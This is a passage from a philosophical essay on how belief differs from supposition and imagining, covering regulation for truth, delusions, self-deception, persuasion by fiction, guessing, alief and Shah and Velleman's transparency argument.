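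Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, explain the contrast in terms of causes. In their example, Alice works in an office where the probability of a fire is 0.005. The alarm sounds with probability 0.98 if there is a fire and 0.15 if there isn't. If Alice supposes indicatively that the alarm is sounding, her probability for a fire rises from 0.005 to 0.032, because she treats the alarm as something she has observed. If she supposes it subjunctively, her probability for a fire stays at 0.005, because she treats the alarm as the result of an outside intervention, such as a malfunction. Her probability that the building will be evacuated rises from 0.16 to 0.98 either way. Gebharter and colleagues calculate the subjunctive figures by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and deleting every arrow that leads into the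 alarm.

Under both rules, the supposed proposition has a probability of 1, so neither kind of supposition gives way to contrary evidence. The rules also allow partial suppositions, in which Alice might raise the probability that the alarm is sounding only to 0.8, but she still sets the figure herself. However, the rules give different probabilities to the causes of the supposed event. An experimenter who expected Alice to start worrying about a fire, and found that she did not, might wrongly conclude that she had failed to suppose that the alarm was sounding. Grammar does not reliably show which kind of supposition a person is making. Gebharter and colleagues give the example that if the King's flag had been flying, he would have been at home in his castle. This conditional is subjunctive in form but seems to treat the flag as evidence.

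Evidence that a person already has can also settle what follows from a subjunctive supposition. The blog post *Supposing the truth* describes someone who has seen a coin tossed and land heads. It argues that her confidence that the coin would have landed heads if it had been tossed should be 1, although this is an odd thing to ask about when she knows that it was tossed. If her opinions already satisfy the supposition, supposing it should not change them. Imaging respects this principle, because possibilities in which the supposition is true keep the probability they had.

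### Revision, discharge and containment

Eva and colleagues describe supposing as "provisional belief revision", in which a person temporarily accepts a proposition and adjusts her other opinions to fit. If supposing imitates belief while it lasts, we should be able to distinguish the two by testing what could disrupt the supposition, what happens when it ends, and how far its effects reach.

The first sign is revision, which is whether evidence against p changes the person's acceptance of p itself. The walker's belief falls from 0.90 to 0.47, while her supposition stays at 1. The evidence has to bear on p, since changes in q occur in both cases. Coin experiments on language models also concern this sign. The size of the change to expect depends on the strength of the evidence and on whether regulation is strong or weak, but no change at all over many pieces of good evidence would count against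 belief.

The second sign is discharge, which is whether the state ends when the frame ends. In logic, a person who has derived q from an assumption p may discharge the assumption, so that she no longer relies on p and keeps only the conclusion "if p, then q". Similarly, when the walker folds up the map, she stops accepting that the ice will hold but still thinks that if it does, she has a 40 per cent chance of being across by noon. She also keeps the fisherman's news, so her confidence that the ice will hold is now 0.47, down from 0.90 at the start. An experimenter who expected it to return to 0.90 might mistake the difference for a supposition that had continued after its frame ended.

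The third sign is containment, or whether the consequences of the state stay inside the frame. Inside the supposition, the walker's confidence that she will arrive by noon is 0.4. Outside it, she has to allow for the ice breaking, in which case she won't cross at all, so her confidence is 0.4 × 0.47, or about 0.19. If she arranged to meet a friend at noon as though the chance were 0.4, she would be using a consequence of the supposition outside the frame. By contrast, she can use what follows from a belief in any relevant plan.

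No single sign is enough to tell a belief from a supposition. The total of 1,234 passes the test of revision but is still a hypothesis. A person can also forget a belief when a conversation ends, which would look like the discharge of a supposition.

### Van Leeuwen's marks of factual belief

Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, arrives at a similar list from psychology. He uses "factual belief" for the attitude people normally take to contents too ordinary to mention, such as that dogs have noses. He gives it three distinguishing features, in addition to its role in producing action.

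A factual belief is evidentially vulnerable. It tends to disappear when it conflicts with what the person perceives, when she realises that it leads to a contradiction, or when it fails to cohere with other evidentially vulnerable states. This has to happen involuntarily, because people also revise some other attitudes in the light of evidence, but can choose not to. When the walker hears about the dog, she may well stop supposing that the ice will hold, since the plan no longer seems worth making. But she could carry on supposing it if she wanted to, whereas she cannot choose to keep her confidence at 90 per cent. Van Leeuwen's mark thus adds to the sign of revision the question of whether the person could have kept the state.

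Belief is also independent of practical setting, meaning that it guides behaviour wherever its content is relevant. Van Leeuwen's beliefs about Napoleon do not usually affect how he orders pizza, but they would if the shop gave a discount for knowing Napoleon trivia. If he merely imagined being Napoleon, he would not give that as a trivia answer. A person who assumes for the sake of argument that coffee causes cancer will talk like someone who believes it, but only during the argument. A state can lack this independence through discharge, when the setting ends, or through containment, while the setting continues.

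The last mark is cognitive governance. One class of attitudes governs another if it supplies the background information for inferences within the other. If you imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat, you go on to imagine it sinking, because you believe that it is marble and that marble sinks. Beliefs therefore govern imaginings, but not the reverse, since imagining the fall does not lead you to believe that the statue is sinking.

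He supports this with experiments on children. In Harris and Kavanaugh (1993), a stuffed bear "poured" pretend milk. When the experimenters asked children to dry the wet part of the floor, the children reliably wiped the spot directly below, though nobody had pointed it out. They were using what they knew about falling liquids. In Golomb and Kuersten (1996), an adult at a pretend picnic took a real bite out of a piece of Playdough standing in for a cookie. The children were surprised, and they would not have been if pretending had led them to believe it was a cookie. These results are good evidence about pretence, but they are not evidence about supposition. On the related case of hypotheses, Van Leeuwen says he knows of no experiments and relies on reflection.

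Containment concerns what gets out of a frame, while governance also concerns what gets in. Governance explains why a supposition can look so responsive to evidence. The walker halved her confidence in q because she *believed* that a dog had fallen through the ice and that people walk around holes. The update came from these beliefs, which are vulnerable to evidence. Similarly, the reader uses her knowledge of trains to work out whether the butler's alibi is any good.

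A person can keep imagining something despite contrary evidence without defying that evidence. A review of Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, compares this to a child who knows that her pretend telephone is really a banana. Telling her so tells her nothing new, and she can go on talking into it. Realistic picturing, like the cook Madelyn's with her leftover soup, does respond to evidence about the real world. If Myers is right about this kind of picturing, it belongs in the first column of the table below.

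| Sign | Belief that p | Supposition that p | Imagining that p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision: does evidence against p change the state? | Yes, and the person cannot simply choose otherwise. In the example, confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.47. | No. In the example, p stays at 1, though evidence can change what follows from it. She may choose to drop it. | Not if the evidence concerns only the real world. New events in the story or game can change it, and so can the person, at will. |
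| Discharge: does the state end when the frame ends? | No. It lasts until evidence removes it or the person forgets it. | Yes. It ends with the argument or the planning and leaves behind a conditional, "if p, then q". | Yes. It ends with the story or game and leaves behind beliefs about what happened in it. |
| Containment: do its consequences stay inside the frame? | No. They are available wherever they are relevant, including inside suppositions and stories. | Yes. Outside the frame, the person has to allow for p being false. | Yes, for the most part, though some effects on belief can leak out. |

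## Beliefs that resist evidence and suppositions that follow it

We can use the signs in the table to tell belief from supposition in clear cases, but other cases are harder. Some people hold on to a conviction whatever evidence anyone shows them, and we still say that they believe it. If such convictions are beliefs, an acceptance can be a belief without being regulated for truth. Other people drop a hypothesis at the first bad result, and we may say that they never believed it. If such hypotheses are not beliefs, regulation for truth is not enough to make an acceptance a belief.

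### Delusion

The diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association makes resistance to conflicting evidence part of the definition of a delusion. Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, discusses several cases. The writer Esmé Weijun Wang had the Cotard delusion, the conviction that one is dead. She once woke her husband to tell him that she, he and the dog were all dead. He said he thought she was alive, but this didn't change her mind, because she took it as only his opinion. People with the Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. Another patient was convinced that an acquaintance loved her, and stayed convinced after he told her on the telephone that he could barely remember who she was.

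If beliefs must respond to evidence and delusions do not, then delusions are not beliefs. Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft treat delusions as imaginings, and Andy Egan treats them as hybrids of belief with desire or imagination. Others, including Lisa Bortolotti, argue that because delusions are beliefs, beliefs need not respond to evidence.

There are good reasons to call delusions beliefs. People act on them, sometimes violently. In a review of 260 Capgras patients, 18 per cent had attacked someone. Dutta (2025) notes in *Delusions Are Beliefs (Just Not the Kind You Thought)* that people also reason from them, although delusions sometimes conflict with what a person does. These reasons will not persuade everyone, since Shah and Velleman leave conduct out of their account of belief.

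Shah and Velleman could also point out that their criterion excludes a delusion only if evidence has no influence on it at all. A patient's refusal to give up the delusion on one occasion does not establish this. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some delusions cannot be falsified in practice, so it is often unclear what would count as decisive evidence against them.

### Self-deception and wishful thinking

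*If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* (Helton 2020) describes a man who tells himself and everyone else that his husband is faithful. Yet he is sad when his husband calls to say that he will be late again, and he asks more questions than he used to. Helton concludes that the man believes his husband is cheating. The criterion supports this conclusion, because the state that produces the sadness and the questions has followed the evidence, while the denial has not.

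In other cases, belief seems to follow a wish rather than the evidence. The main example in *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* is a gravely ill patient who comes to believe that she will recover, partly because she wants to and partly because she thinks confidence will improve her chances. She may form this belief without any new evidence, by picturing herself in good health at some later date. According to the article, even if she recovers against the odds, her belief did not aim at truth, because its purpose was recovery.

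A defender of the truth aim might answer that the patient does not really believe she will recover, because she would hardly be astonished to get worse, whereas someone who believes there is popcorn on the table is astonished to find none. The article replies that this may describe a patient who is only trying to convince herself, but that she may succeed, and then she does believe it.

Another defence is that the patient's belief aims at both truth and recovery. The article makes the more modest claim that evidence *constrains* belief. The patient may believe that she will recover, but if tests show that she is still ill, she cannot rationally believe that she has already recovered. Similarly, someone who goes for a walk stays within the law without aiming to.

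This is a good objection to the claim that every belief aims at truth, but it does little to undermine weak regulation, because a constraint is a kind of influence. The patient would be a counterexample to weak regulation only if nothing her doctors told her could reduce her confidence.

### Persuasion by fiction

Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti base their case against the truth-aim account on three experiments with readers of fiction.

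Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) gave participants a story in which an escaped psychiatric patient stabs a girl to death while she is shopping at a mall with her sister. They labelled it a short story for some participants and a newspaper report for others. Afterwards, participants rated how absorbed they had been and how far they agreed with statements the plot suggested, such as that malls are unsafe. The more absorbed participants agreed more with these statements. The label made no difference, even among those who remembered it correctly.

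People who already distrusted malls might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock tested this by asking fifty people for their opinions five to nine weeks before they read the story, and these opinions did not predict how absorbed they became. Green (2004) tried to control absorption, using a story about a gay man who meets homophobia at a fraternity reunion. She told some participants to read as if relaxing at home and others to think carefully about the arguments, but the instructions did not change how absorbed they said they were. So although absorption and agreement went together in both studies, neither study establishes that absorption caused agreement.

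Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio (2006) had participants read four stories, each of which mentioned eight facts, half of them incorrectly. For example, a character says that the main tool for navigating by the stars is the sextant in one version of a story and the compass in the other. The participants then took a general knowledge test of 96 questions, 64 of them about facts from the stories, with instructions not to guess. The researchers warned some participants, before or after reading, that fiction writers take liberties with facts and that some of the information might be incorrect. Those participants made fewer errors overall, but they were no less likely to give the specific wrong answers they had read.

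Steglich-Petersen supports his claim that regulation is weak by pointing out that bias and inattention affect even careful deliberation. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti reply that absorption makes regulation weaker still, so there is no minimum level that all beliefs share. But they have established only a difference in degree, and beliefs can differ greatly in degree while all meeting a minimum. They answer that Steglich-Petersen would not have stressed the weakness of ordinary deliberation if differences in degree did not matter, and that a very low minimum explains less about deliberate belief. The second point is a serious difficulty for a theory that uses the aim of truth to explain how people deliberate, but it does not show that the readers' beliefs fall below the minimum.

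To show that a belief resists evidence, an experimenter would have to present evidence against it and find that the belief did not change. Marsh and Fazio gave participants only a general warning. They did not tell them that sailors don't use a compass to find their position by the stars, and most participants would presumably have accepted that correction. Anna Ichino and Gregory Currie note that in other experiments of this kind, readers returned to their earlier opinions within hours or days. They take this as a reason to doubt that the readers ever formed beliefs, whereas Steglich-Petersen takes it as a sign that the readers formed beliefs and evidence later corrected them.

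On this last question, Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti seem to be right that the states are beliefs. The participants reported them sincerely, and a person can form a belief and give it up within a single conversation. If the states didn't count as beliefs because they respond poorly to evidence, many superstitions and prejudices wouldn't count either.

Another defence of the truth aim is that readers take the author to be telling them about the real world, as writers of realistic stories often are. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti reply that a reader who has been warned has no justification for relying on the author. That is true of Marsh and Fazio's participants, but weak regulation does not require justification. Someone who trusts an unreliable witness still forms her belief in response to what she takes to be evidence.

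### Working hypotheses and policies

The criterion also has to exclude acceptances that follow the evidence without being beliefs. A plant scientist wants to know what is killing a field of wheat. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is a virus and a 30 per cent chance that it is a fungus, but testing for the fungus takes a day and testing for the virus takes a month. So she adopts the fungus as her working hypothesis. She looks for spores on the leaves and drops the hypothesis when she finds none. Her acceptance followed the evidence, but she never believed that a fungus was killing the wheat, since she thought it probably was not.

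Shah and Velleman would appeal here to the standard of correctness, as they did with the column of figures. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that guesses, hypotheses and conjectures can also be evaluated for truth. So their answer depends on the stronger claim that falsehood is a fault in a belief but not in a hypothesis, which goes beyond regulation.

Regulation alone can partly distinguish belief from supposition if we separate the scientist's confidence from her hypothesis. If a new kit makes the virus test as quick as the fungus test, she will probably switch to the virus hypothesis, but her confidence in each explanation will not change, because she has learned nothing about the wheat. Evidence affects her confidence directly, but it affects her hypothesis only through her confidence and her judgement of what is worth testing.

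That settles the matter only on the strong reading of regulation. The weak reading had to allow other influences so that the ill patient's belief would count as regulated by truth, and the same allowance means that a hypothesis counts too. Van Leeuwen's requirement that beliefs give way involuntarily does more to distinguish the two, since the scientist could have kept looking for spores for another week if she had wanted to.

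The lawyer's premise is easier to exclude. A defence lawyer plans her questions, witnesses and closing speech on the premise that her client is innocent, so the premise is a policy acceptance in Cohen and Bratman's sense. When she reads the forensic report, she may become almost certain that he is guilty, but she keeps the premise, so the criterion rightly implies that it is not a belief.

Some policy acceptances follow evidence. Imagine that a judge tells a juror to ignore a confession because the police obtained it illegally. She weighs the rest of the evidence carefully, finds that it falls short, and accepts for the purposes of the verdict that the defendant did not do it. If a new witness had placed him at the scene, she would have accepted the opposite. Yet she believes that he did it, because she cannot forget the confession. Her acceptance is weakly regulated for truth, even though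 she does not believe what she accepts.

Shah and Velleman would do better to reply that the juror's verdict follows only the evidence that the rules admit, whereas the confession changed her belief whether she liked it or not. The alternative reply, that she does not regard the defendant's innocence as true in any way and therefore accepts nothing in Velleman's sense, is awkward for them because they cite Bratman's policies as an example of another cognitive attitude that moves people as belief does.

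### Guessing and the weighing of aims

Guesses are a harder case for the view that belief aims at truth. In *Does Belief Have an Aim?*, Owens (2003) defines an attitude to p as aiming at truth if and only if anyone who takes it does so with the purpose of taking it only if p is true. Unlike a supposition, a guess meets this definition, because someone who guesses is trying to get the answer right and fails if the guess is false.

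Guesses are also like beliefs in that people cannot form either one at will. Owens imagines being offered a million dollars to guess that he is exactly seven feet tall. He could say the words, but he could not make the guess, because he would not be trying to get his height right. In the same way, nobody can shoot at a goal by deliberately throwing the ball into the stands.

If truth is an aim in the ordinary sense, it should compete with a person's other aims, as it does in guessing. In Owens's example, a quiz master asks whether the earth's population is greater than 7 billion, with a million dollars at stake. Owens has no evidence, but he wins nothing if he doesn't answer, so it is sensible for him to guess "yes". If the quiz master were about to read out a series of clues, it might be sensible to wait for a few of them. How much evidence a reasonable guess needs therefore depends on what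 else the guesser wants.

The prize makes it reasonable to guess that there are more than 7 billion people, but not to believe it. Owens considers several ways a defender of the truth aim could explain this difference.

- Believers might care more than guessers about avoiding error. But no sane person cares more about avoiding a false belief about population than about a 50 per cent chance of a million dollars, and a rational person still suspends judgement.
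- Avoiding error might be the believer's only aim. In that case the best policy would be to believe nothing.
- The truth aim might compete only with other intellectual aims, such as having views on many subjects. Owens doubts that we can separate these from practical aims, since how much we want an opinion on a subject depends on why it matters to us. And if everything else we care about is irrelevant to belief, it becomes harder to see why we should follow the rules of evidence, which the aim was meant to explain.
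- The truth aim might explain only why evidence matters, and leave open how much of it a belief needs. Owens answers that the word "aim" then explains nothing, because the ordinary notion of an aim is of something that one can weigh against other things.

Owens concludes that truth may be belief's standard of correctness but is not its purpose. A person can tell herself that it is time to guess, and then guess, but she cannot make herself believe something by telling herself that she has considered the question long enough.

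A defender may reply that a person weighs the aim of truth against her other aims earlier, when she decides whether a question is worth her time. Owens anticipates this by distinguishing inquiry from belief. Someone can stop investigating out of boredom without having formed a view, or carry on after forming one because she needs to convince somebody else. Velleman has a better reply, which is that a subpersonal system pursuing the aim would not weigh it against the person's other wishes. But the aim then explains much less than it was supposed to, because the function of a system inside a person does not by itself give that person a reason to follow the evidence.

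Owens's argument does not undermine the claim that belief is regulated for truth, since regulation concerns how an acceptance changes, not what purpose it serves. Guesses still give us reason to doubt that regulation is enough for belief. A contestant who changes her guess with each clue responds to evidence about as closely as anyone could. She also meets Shah and Velleman's condition for making a judgement, because she is trying to get the answer right. However, she is not convinced that she has got it right. Owens points out that we could exclude guesses by adding this conviction to the definition of aiming at truth, but he thinks the addition would be arbitrary. It would also define the aim in terms of belief, when the aim was meant to explain what belief is.

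### Alief

A walker steps onto black ice so clear that she can see the lake bed. She has measured the ice and knows it would hold a truck, but her stomach lurches and she creeps back towards the shore. Tamar Gendler introduced the word "alief" in 2008 for the state that moves people in such cases. An alief is an automatic, habitual response that combines a representation, a feeling and an impulse to act, here something like "deep water below, danger, get off". Her examples include visitors who tremble on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon although they believe it is safe.

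An account that defined belief by its effects on conduct might have to say that the walker believes the ice is unsafe. Regulation for truth gives the better answer that she believes it is safe, because her measurements settled her belief even though they did not change her alief. She may become calmer after a dozen crossings, but that would be because she had got used to the sight, and measuring the ice could not have had that effect.

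However, alief raises a problem for Shah and Velleman's argument for weak regulation, which relies partly on the air passenger with a phobia. Using Gendler's distinction, we can say that she believes the plane is safe and alieves that it is not. If so, her phobia does not support weak regulation, and the argument has to rest on cases of wishful thinking such as the ill patient's.

It can be hard to tell which state someone is in. Helton notes that philosophers disagree about whether the prejudices that people sincerely disavow are beliefs. Such a prejudice may persist because evidence cannot change it, or because the person has never paid attention to the evidence.

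### The capacity to revise

Several philosophers favour a repair that requires only that a believer *can* respond to evidence. On Helton's version, a person who believes p and has strong, undefeated evidence that p is false is able to revise the belief with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has. Revising it means holding it less strongly, suspending it or dropping it. She need not be able to do this at will, just as she can recognise a friend's voice without deciding to.

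This is less demanding than the claim that people are strongly inclined to follow the evidence, which conflicts with much research on how stubborn people are. It also concerns only revision, so Helton can allow that people believe whatever they read by default, as long as they can drop the belief later. The experiments on fiction therefore do not threaten the view.

The argument has two premises.

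1. If a person believes p and has strong, undefeated evidence that p is false, she is rationally obliged to revise her belief, although other obligations may outweigh this one.
2. If she is rationally obliged to revise a state, she can revise it with the mechanisms and skills she already has.

It follows that a person with such evidence can revise her belief, so a state she could not revise is not a belief. The second premise is a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". Helton supports it with the example of a text in Mandarin. Someone who reads Mandarin might be obliged to change her mind in response to the text, but someone who doesn't cannot be, even if she could take lessons.

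Sharon Ryan objects that you might love a friend so much that you cannot believe she stole from you, despite overwhelming evidence. You ought to change your mind, but you can't. Helton replies that affection is a mental state, not a mechanism or a skill. If you would change your mind once the affection faded, you already have the capacity to do so, and the affection only prevents you from using it.

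In one example, Sheryl learns from excellent evidence that the farmer's market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one opinion. The market moves to Sundays, and her friends repeatedly tell her so, but she still turns up every Friday. Helton accepts the surprising consequence that Sheryl no longer believes the market is on Fridays, and that her state must be some other attitude, such as a supposition or a pretence.

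This is hard to accept, because Sheryl's state does not end when any frame ends and it affects everything she does on a Friday, so it behaves like neither a supposition nor a pretence. Helton replies that sincerity, action and use in reasoning do not guarantee belief, even together. Her example is Carolyn, the heroine of the novel *Uncle Vampire*, who maintains a pervasive fantasy that her uncle is a vampire because she cannot face that he molests her. But Carolyn's fantasy hides a conflicting belief, whereas Sheryl has no other opinion about when the market is.

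Helton's answer to the objection that rules of rationality cannot guide anyone's conduct also raises a problem for the argument. Helton compares a norm to "a measuring tape, not a whip". A measuring tape can show that a wall is crooked even if nobody can straighten it. If the norm of revision works this way, Sheryl's state can fall short of it even if she can do nothing about that, and the second premise loses much of its appeal. We might then say that her belief is defective but that she is not to blame.

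### Do delusions respond to evidence?

Flores also holds, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, that belief requires a capacity to respond to evidence. In the paper on delusions, Flores adds that people with delusions have this capacity. A person can have it and yet seldom respond to evidence because something interferes, just as someone who can run ten kilometres in forty minutes may fail to do so when tired, injured or bored.

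As evidence, Flores notes that patients engage with what people tell them. A woman known as J.K., who claimed to be dead, agreed that she could feel her heart beat but concluded that in her unique case this was not evidence of being alive. Flores compares this with the way people explain away evidence against beliefs they cherish. Some patients also avoid evidence. Wang did so because proof that she was alive was also evidence that she was insane. Avoiding evidence would be puzzling if the evidence could not change one's mind.

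Some patients do change their minds. LU, another woman who thought she was dead, told her examiners that she had known her grandmother was dead because her grandmother's eyes were closed and she did not move. LU admitted that she herself was moving and talking, and became less certain that she was dead. Her delusion was gone within a week. Cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist helps patients test their delusions against evidence, also reduces conviction on average. Flores acknowledges, however, that most of the effects are small to medium and that many patients do not benefit.

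On this account, a mixture of experiences, motives and biases interferes with how these beliefs respond to evidence. A Capgras patient recognises his wife's face but lacks the usual emotional response to it, so she seems wrong every time he looks at her. Giving up the delusion would also mean admitting that something is seriously wrong with his mind. People with delusions also tend to find a wider range of explanations plausible than others do, which makes counter-evidence easier to explain away.

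If Flores is right, delusions can be beliefs without refuting the criterion, but the evidence is uneven. J.K.'s reasoning shows that she understood the objection, but she may still have been unable to yield to it. LU recovered after her conversation with the examiners, but delusions often pass, and one case cannot show that the conversation ended her delusion.

### What would prove a capacity

Any appeal to capacities risks explaining every result. If a patient gives up her delusion, an investigator can say she had the capacity to respond to evidence, and if she keeps it, that something interfered. To avoid this, the investigator would have to say in advance what is interfering, remove it, and predict that the patient will then respond. If she did not, that would have to count against the claim that she has the capacity.

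The intervention must also not create the ability it is supposed to reveal. Flores argues that a few sessions of therapy could hardly rebuild a patient's mind, so she must already have had the capacity. That is plausible where the therapist only draws her attention to evidence. But Flores also cites training that teaches patients to spot biases in their thinking and avoid them. This seems closer to teaching a new ability than to helping patients use one they already have. By Helton's standard, a skill acquired in training does not show what the patient could do before it.

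A weaker conviction doesn't show that a patient has responded to evidence, since a drug might remove the conviction or a sympathetic therapist might make her less anxious. The investigator could compare patients who discuss the evidence with patients who get equally friendly attention but talk about something else. It would be better still to vary the evidence. If a Capgras patient's conviction fell further when his wife recalled something only she could know than when she recalled something any impostor could have looked up, it would be hard to deny that he was responding to the evidence.

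The capacity to respond to evidence also belongs to a particular person and concerns a particular proposition. Flores admits that delusions have many causes and that the argument covering all of them is inductive. An average improvement across a group shows that some members can respond to evidence, but not whether the patients who did not improve had a capacity that something blocked or were in Sheryl's position.

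## Transparency and the standard of correctness

Wishes, absorbing stories and illness can make a person's beliefs less responsive to evidence. Yet when she consciously asks herself whether to believe something, she seems able to answer only by considering whether it is true. Nishi Shah pointed out this contrast in *How Truth Governs Belief* (2003). Two years later, he and Velleman used it to argue that regulation for truth is only part of what makes an acceptance a belief.

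### From whether to believe it to whether it is true

A stranger tells a walker that the ice at the far end of the lake is a foot thick, and she wonders whether to believe it. She thinks about how cold the nights have been and whether he has been out there with a drill. She goes straight from wondering whether to believe the claim to thinking about the ice, without first having to persuade herself that the ice is what she should think about.

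Shah calls this transparency. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Explaining Doxastic Transparency*, quotes his formulation, on which a person who asks herself whether to believe that p must immediately recognise that this question is "settled by, and only by, answering the question whether p is ...". Once the walker is satisfied that the ice is a foot thick, she has nothing further to decide, not even whether the belief would be pleasant or useful. She also moves from asking whether to believe it to asking whether it is true without inference. If truth were an optional aim, she would need what Shah calls a bridge premise, such as that it is good to have a true belief about the ice, and she could reject that premise.

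Supposing and imagining are different from believing. The walker may know that the ice is thin and still suppose that it is thick, to work out how long the crossing would take. Wald (2015), in *Transparency and Reasons for Belief*, points out that he can imagine having won an award because it would make him happy, but he can't believe it for that reason. Pascal, who argued that belief in God is a good bet, saw that accepting his argument would not make anyone believe, so he advised people to go to church and take communion, hoping that the evidence would come to look different to them.

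Transparency does not make people impartial. A man who wonders whether his wife is cheating on him may discount good evidence because he can't bear the thought. But according to Wald, he cannot consciously settle the question on that basis. Wald cites research on motivated reasoning, in which people with an incentive to reach a conclusion spent longer looking at evidence for it and searching their memories for supporting examples. The incentive seems to have worked by changing what they took the evidence to be. These experiments fit Shah's claim, though they could not show that incentives work only in this way.

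One part of Shah's formulation is too strong. Steglich-Petersen (2013), in *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief*, reports that he can easily ask himself whether to believe in life after death, consider whether the belief would be a comfort, and conclude that it would be better to have it, without thereby acquiring it. He therefore restates transparency as the claim that a person can consciously decide whether to believe that p, in a way that leads directly to a belief, only on the basis of considerations that she *takes* to bear on whether p is true. She may be wrong that they do, like someone who starts to believe in God because of a cross-shaped pattern on a piece of toast.

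### Finding out what one already believes

Philosophers also use "transparency" for a point about self-knowledge that Gareth Evans made in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) and Richard Moran later developed. If someone asks the walker whether she believes that the ice is thick, she will usually answer by thinking about the ice, not by examining her own mind. But here she is trying to find out a fact about herself, whereas in Shah's case she is trying to make up her mind.

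Shah and Velleman say the question "Do I believe that p?" can ask either what a person believed before the question came up or what she believes by the time she answers. They compare this to being asked whether you intend to vote. If the question is about your intentions at the moment of answering, you can decide to vote and then truthfully say yes, but deciding can't make "yes" true if the question is about your intentions up to now.

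The walker can find out what she already believes by asking herself "Is the ice thick?" and noticing her first response. She must not reason about it, since reasoning might change the belief she is trying to discover. If she wants to find out what she believes by the time she answers, she can reason as much as she likes, because she will normally believe what she concludes.

Neither method is infallible. The air passenger with a phobia could truthfully think, "The plane will be safe, but I don't believe it." This is a form of Moore's paradox, the oddity of asserting something while denying that one believes it. Shah and Velleman think the passenger is irrational, because her reasoning has failed to determine her belief. They regard Shah's kind of transparency as the basic one, because someone who reasons about p to learn what she now believes does so by forming a belief about p.

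### The argument from transparency

Shah argued against the view Velleman held in 2000, that regulation for truth is enough to make an acceptance a belief.

1. A person who deliberates about whether to believe that p treats only the question whether p as relevant, and moves to it without inference.
2. Wishes and other influences that have nothing to do with evidence affect some beliefs.
3. If only strongly regulated acceptances could be beliefs, the beliefs that wishes affect would not be beliefs.
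4. If weakly regulated acceptances can be beliefs, knowing what a belief is gives a person no reason to ignore everything except truth when she deliberates.
5. So regulation for truth, whether strong or weak, cannot account for both transparency and wishful belief.
6. Transparency and wishful belief are both to be expected if the concept of belief includes a standard of correctness, on which a belief is correct if and only if it is true.
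7. So the concept of belief probably includes this standard.

The middle steps are known as the teleologist's dilemma, after teleologists, who explain belief by its aim. To see the force of step 4, suppose the walker thinks of a belief as an acceptance that evidence influences to some extent. Her concept of belief would then not exclude her wish to be home by noon, because she could give some weight to that wish and some to her measurements and still expect to end up with a belief.

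Shah and Velleman explain step 6 by describing deliberation as reasoning about whether to do something, with the aim of doing it or not doing it in accordance with the norms for doing it. Someone who wonders whether to believe that p thinks of the possible outcome as a belief, and so as something that will be correct only if p is true. She is therefore committed to considering only whether p is true. Someone who wonders whether to suppose that p has not yet applied any standard, and may decide on the basis of usefulness or curiosity.

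This explanation allows wishes to influence beliefs because the standard of correctness guides a person only when she uses the concept of belief, and most beliefs form without anyone thinking of them as beliefs. Even when she deliberates, a wish may have some influence, provided that she does not acknowledge it as relevant.

Another handout from the Harvard seminar, *Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* (2011), suggests that the teleologist could respond that belief is strongly regulated in conscious deliberation and weakly regulated elsewhere. It also gives the best reply, which is that wishes influence people even while they deliberate, so their beliefs are not strongly regulated then, although they treat only evidence as relevant. According to the handout, Shah thinks that even strong regulation would not explain transparency. This is presumably because the walker would have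 to reason that only evidence can give her a belief and so she had better look for some, whereas transparency involves no such reasoning.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how much better the explanation in step 6 is than its rivals.

### Does deliberation bring its own aim?

Steglich-Petersen's first rival explanation, from 2006, was that a person adopts the aim of believing truly when she asks whether to believe something. On this view the dilemma disappears, because beliefs in general may be weakly regulated by truth even though a person who is deliberating pursues truth alone, as far as she is aware.

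Sullivan-Bissett replies with Owens's point that a person can weigh her aims against each other. Suppose a woman has strong evidence that her partner is unfaithful, but needs to stay calm until she has finished a paper. If truth were an ordinary aim, she could put it second and decline to form the belief, but she cannot. So either truth is not an aim in the ordinary sense, or it is one but does not explain transparency.

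Steglich-Petersen gave up this explanation for a different reason. Philosophers disagree about whether only truth matters in deciding what to believe, so it would be strange if merely understanding the word "belief" made it impossible to be guided by anything else. He objects to Shah and Velleman's account on the same ground.

His later explanation starts from the fact that someone who tries to decide whether p is *true*, without any thought of belief, can also rely only on considerations that she takes to bear on p. The two cases are so similar that they should have one explanation, and it can't be the concept of belief, because this person isn't using it. He proposes that nobody can do something with a certain aim while aware that doing it won't further that aim. If a man says that he rolls over in bed twice every morning to improve his health, and that he knows it makes no difference to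 his health, we doubt one of the claims. Similarly, the walker can't be trying to find out whether the ice is thick if she goes by how much she would like it to be.

Steglich-Petersen extends this to transparency by suggesting that "whether to believe that p" usually just means "whether p". Bob reads one forecast of sun on the Costa Brava and another of cloud. He exclaims, "Now I wonder what to believe!" and looks up which forecaster is more reliable. He is wondering about the weather. On another day, Bob wonders whether it would be a good idea to adopt a belief in the afterlife despite the lack of evidence. Here he is asking about belief, and his question does not immediately become the question whether there is an afterlife. So the move from a question about belief to a question about truth is immediate only when the two are really the same question.

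In Shah and Velleman's example, a listener hears the president assert that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction and asks, "Should I believe that?" Steglich-Petersen thinks the listener is asking either whether the assertion is true or whether to trust the president. Neither question requires the listener to think about the nature of belief.

This is a good explanation of why no inference takes place. It might still seem puzzling that people can ask what is true by asking what to believe, but not by asking what to suppose. Shah and Velleman would say this is because belief has a standard of correctness that supposition lacks, but the way beliefs form explains it more simply. When a person decides that p is true, she normally comes to believe it, whereas she can decide that p is true without supposing anything.

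### May and ought

Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The Transparent Failure of Norms to Keep Up Standards of Belief*, attack step 6. They argue that the rule that a belief is correct if and only if it is true can't require a person to believe every truth, because she would then be obliged to have beliefs about the number of blades of grass on every private lawn in London. Shah and Velleman agree, and hold that the standard forbids false beliefs but only permits true ones.

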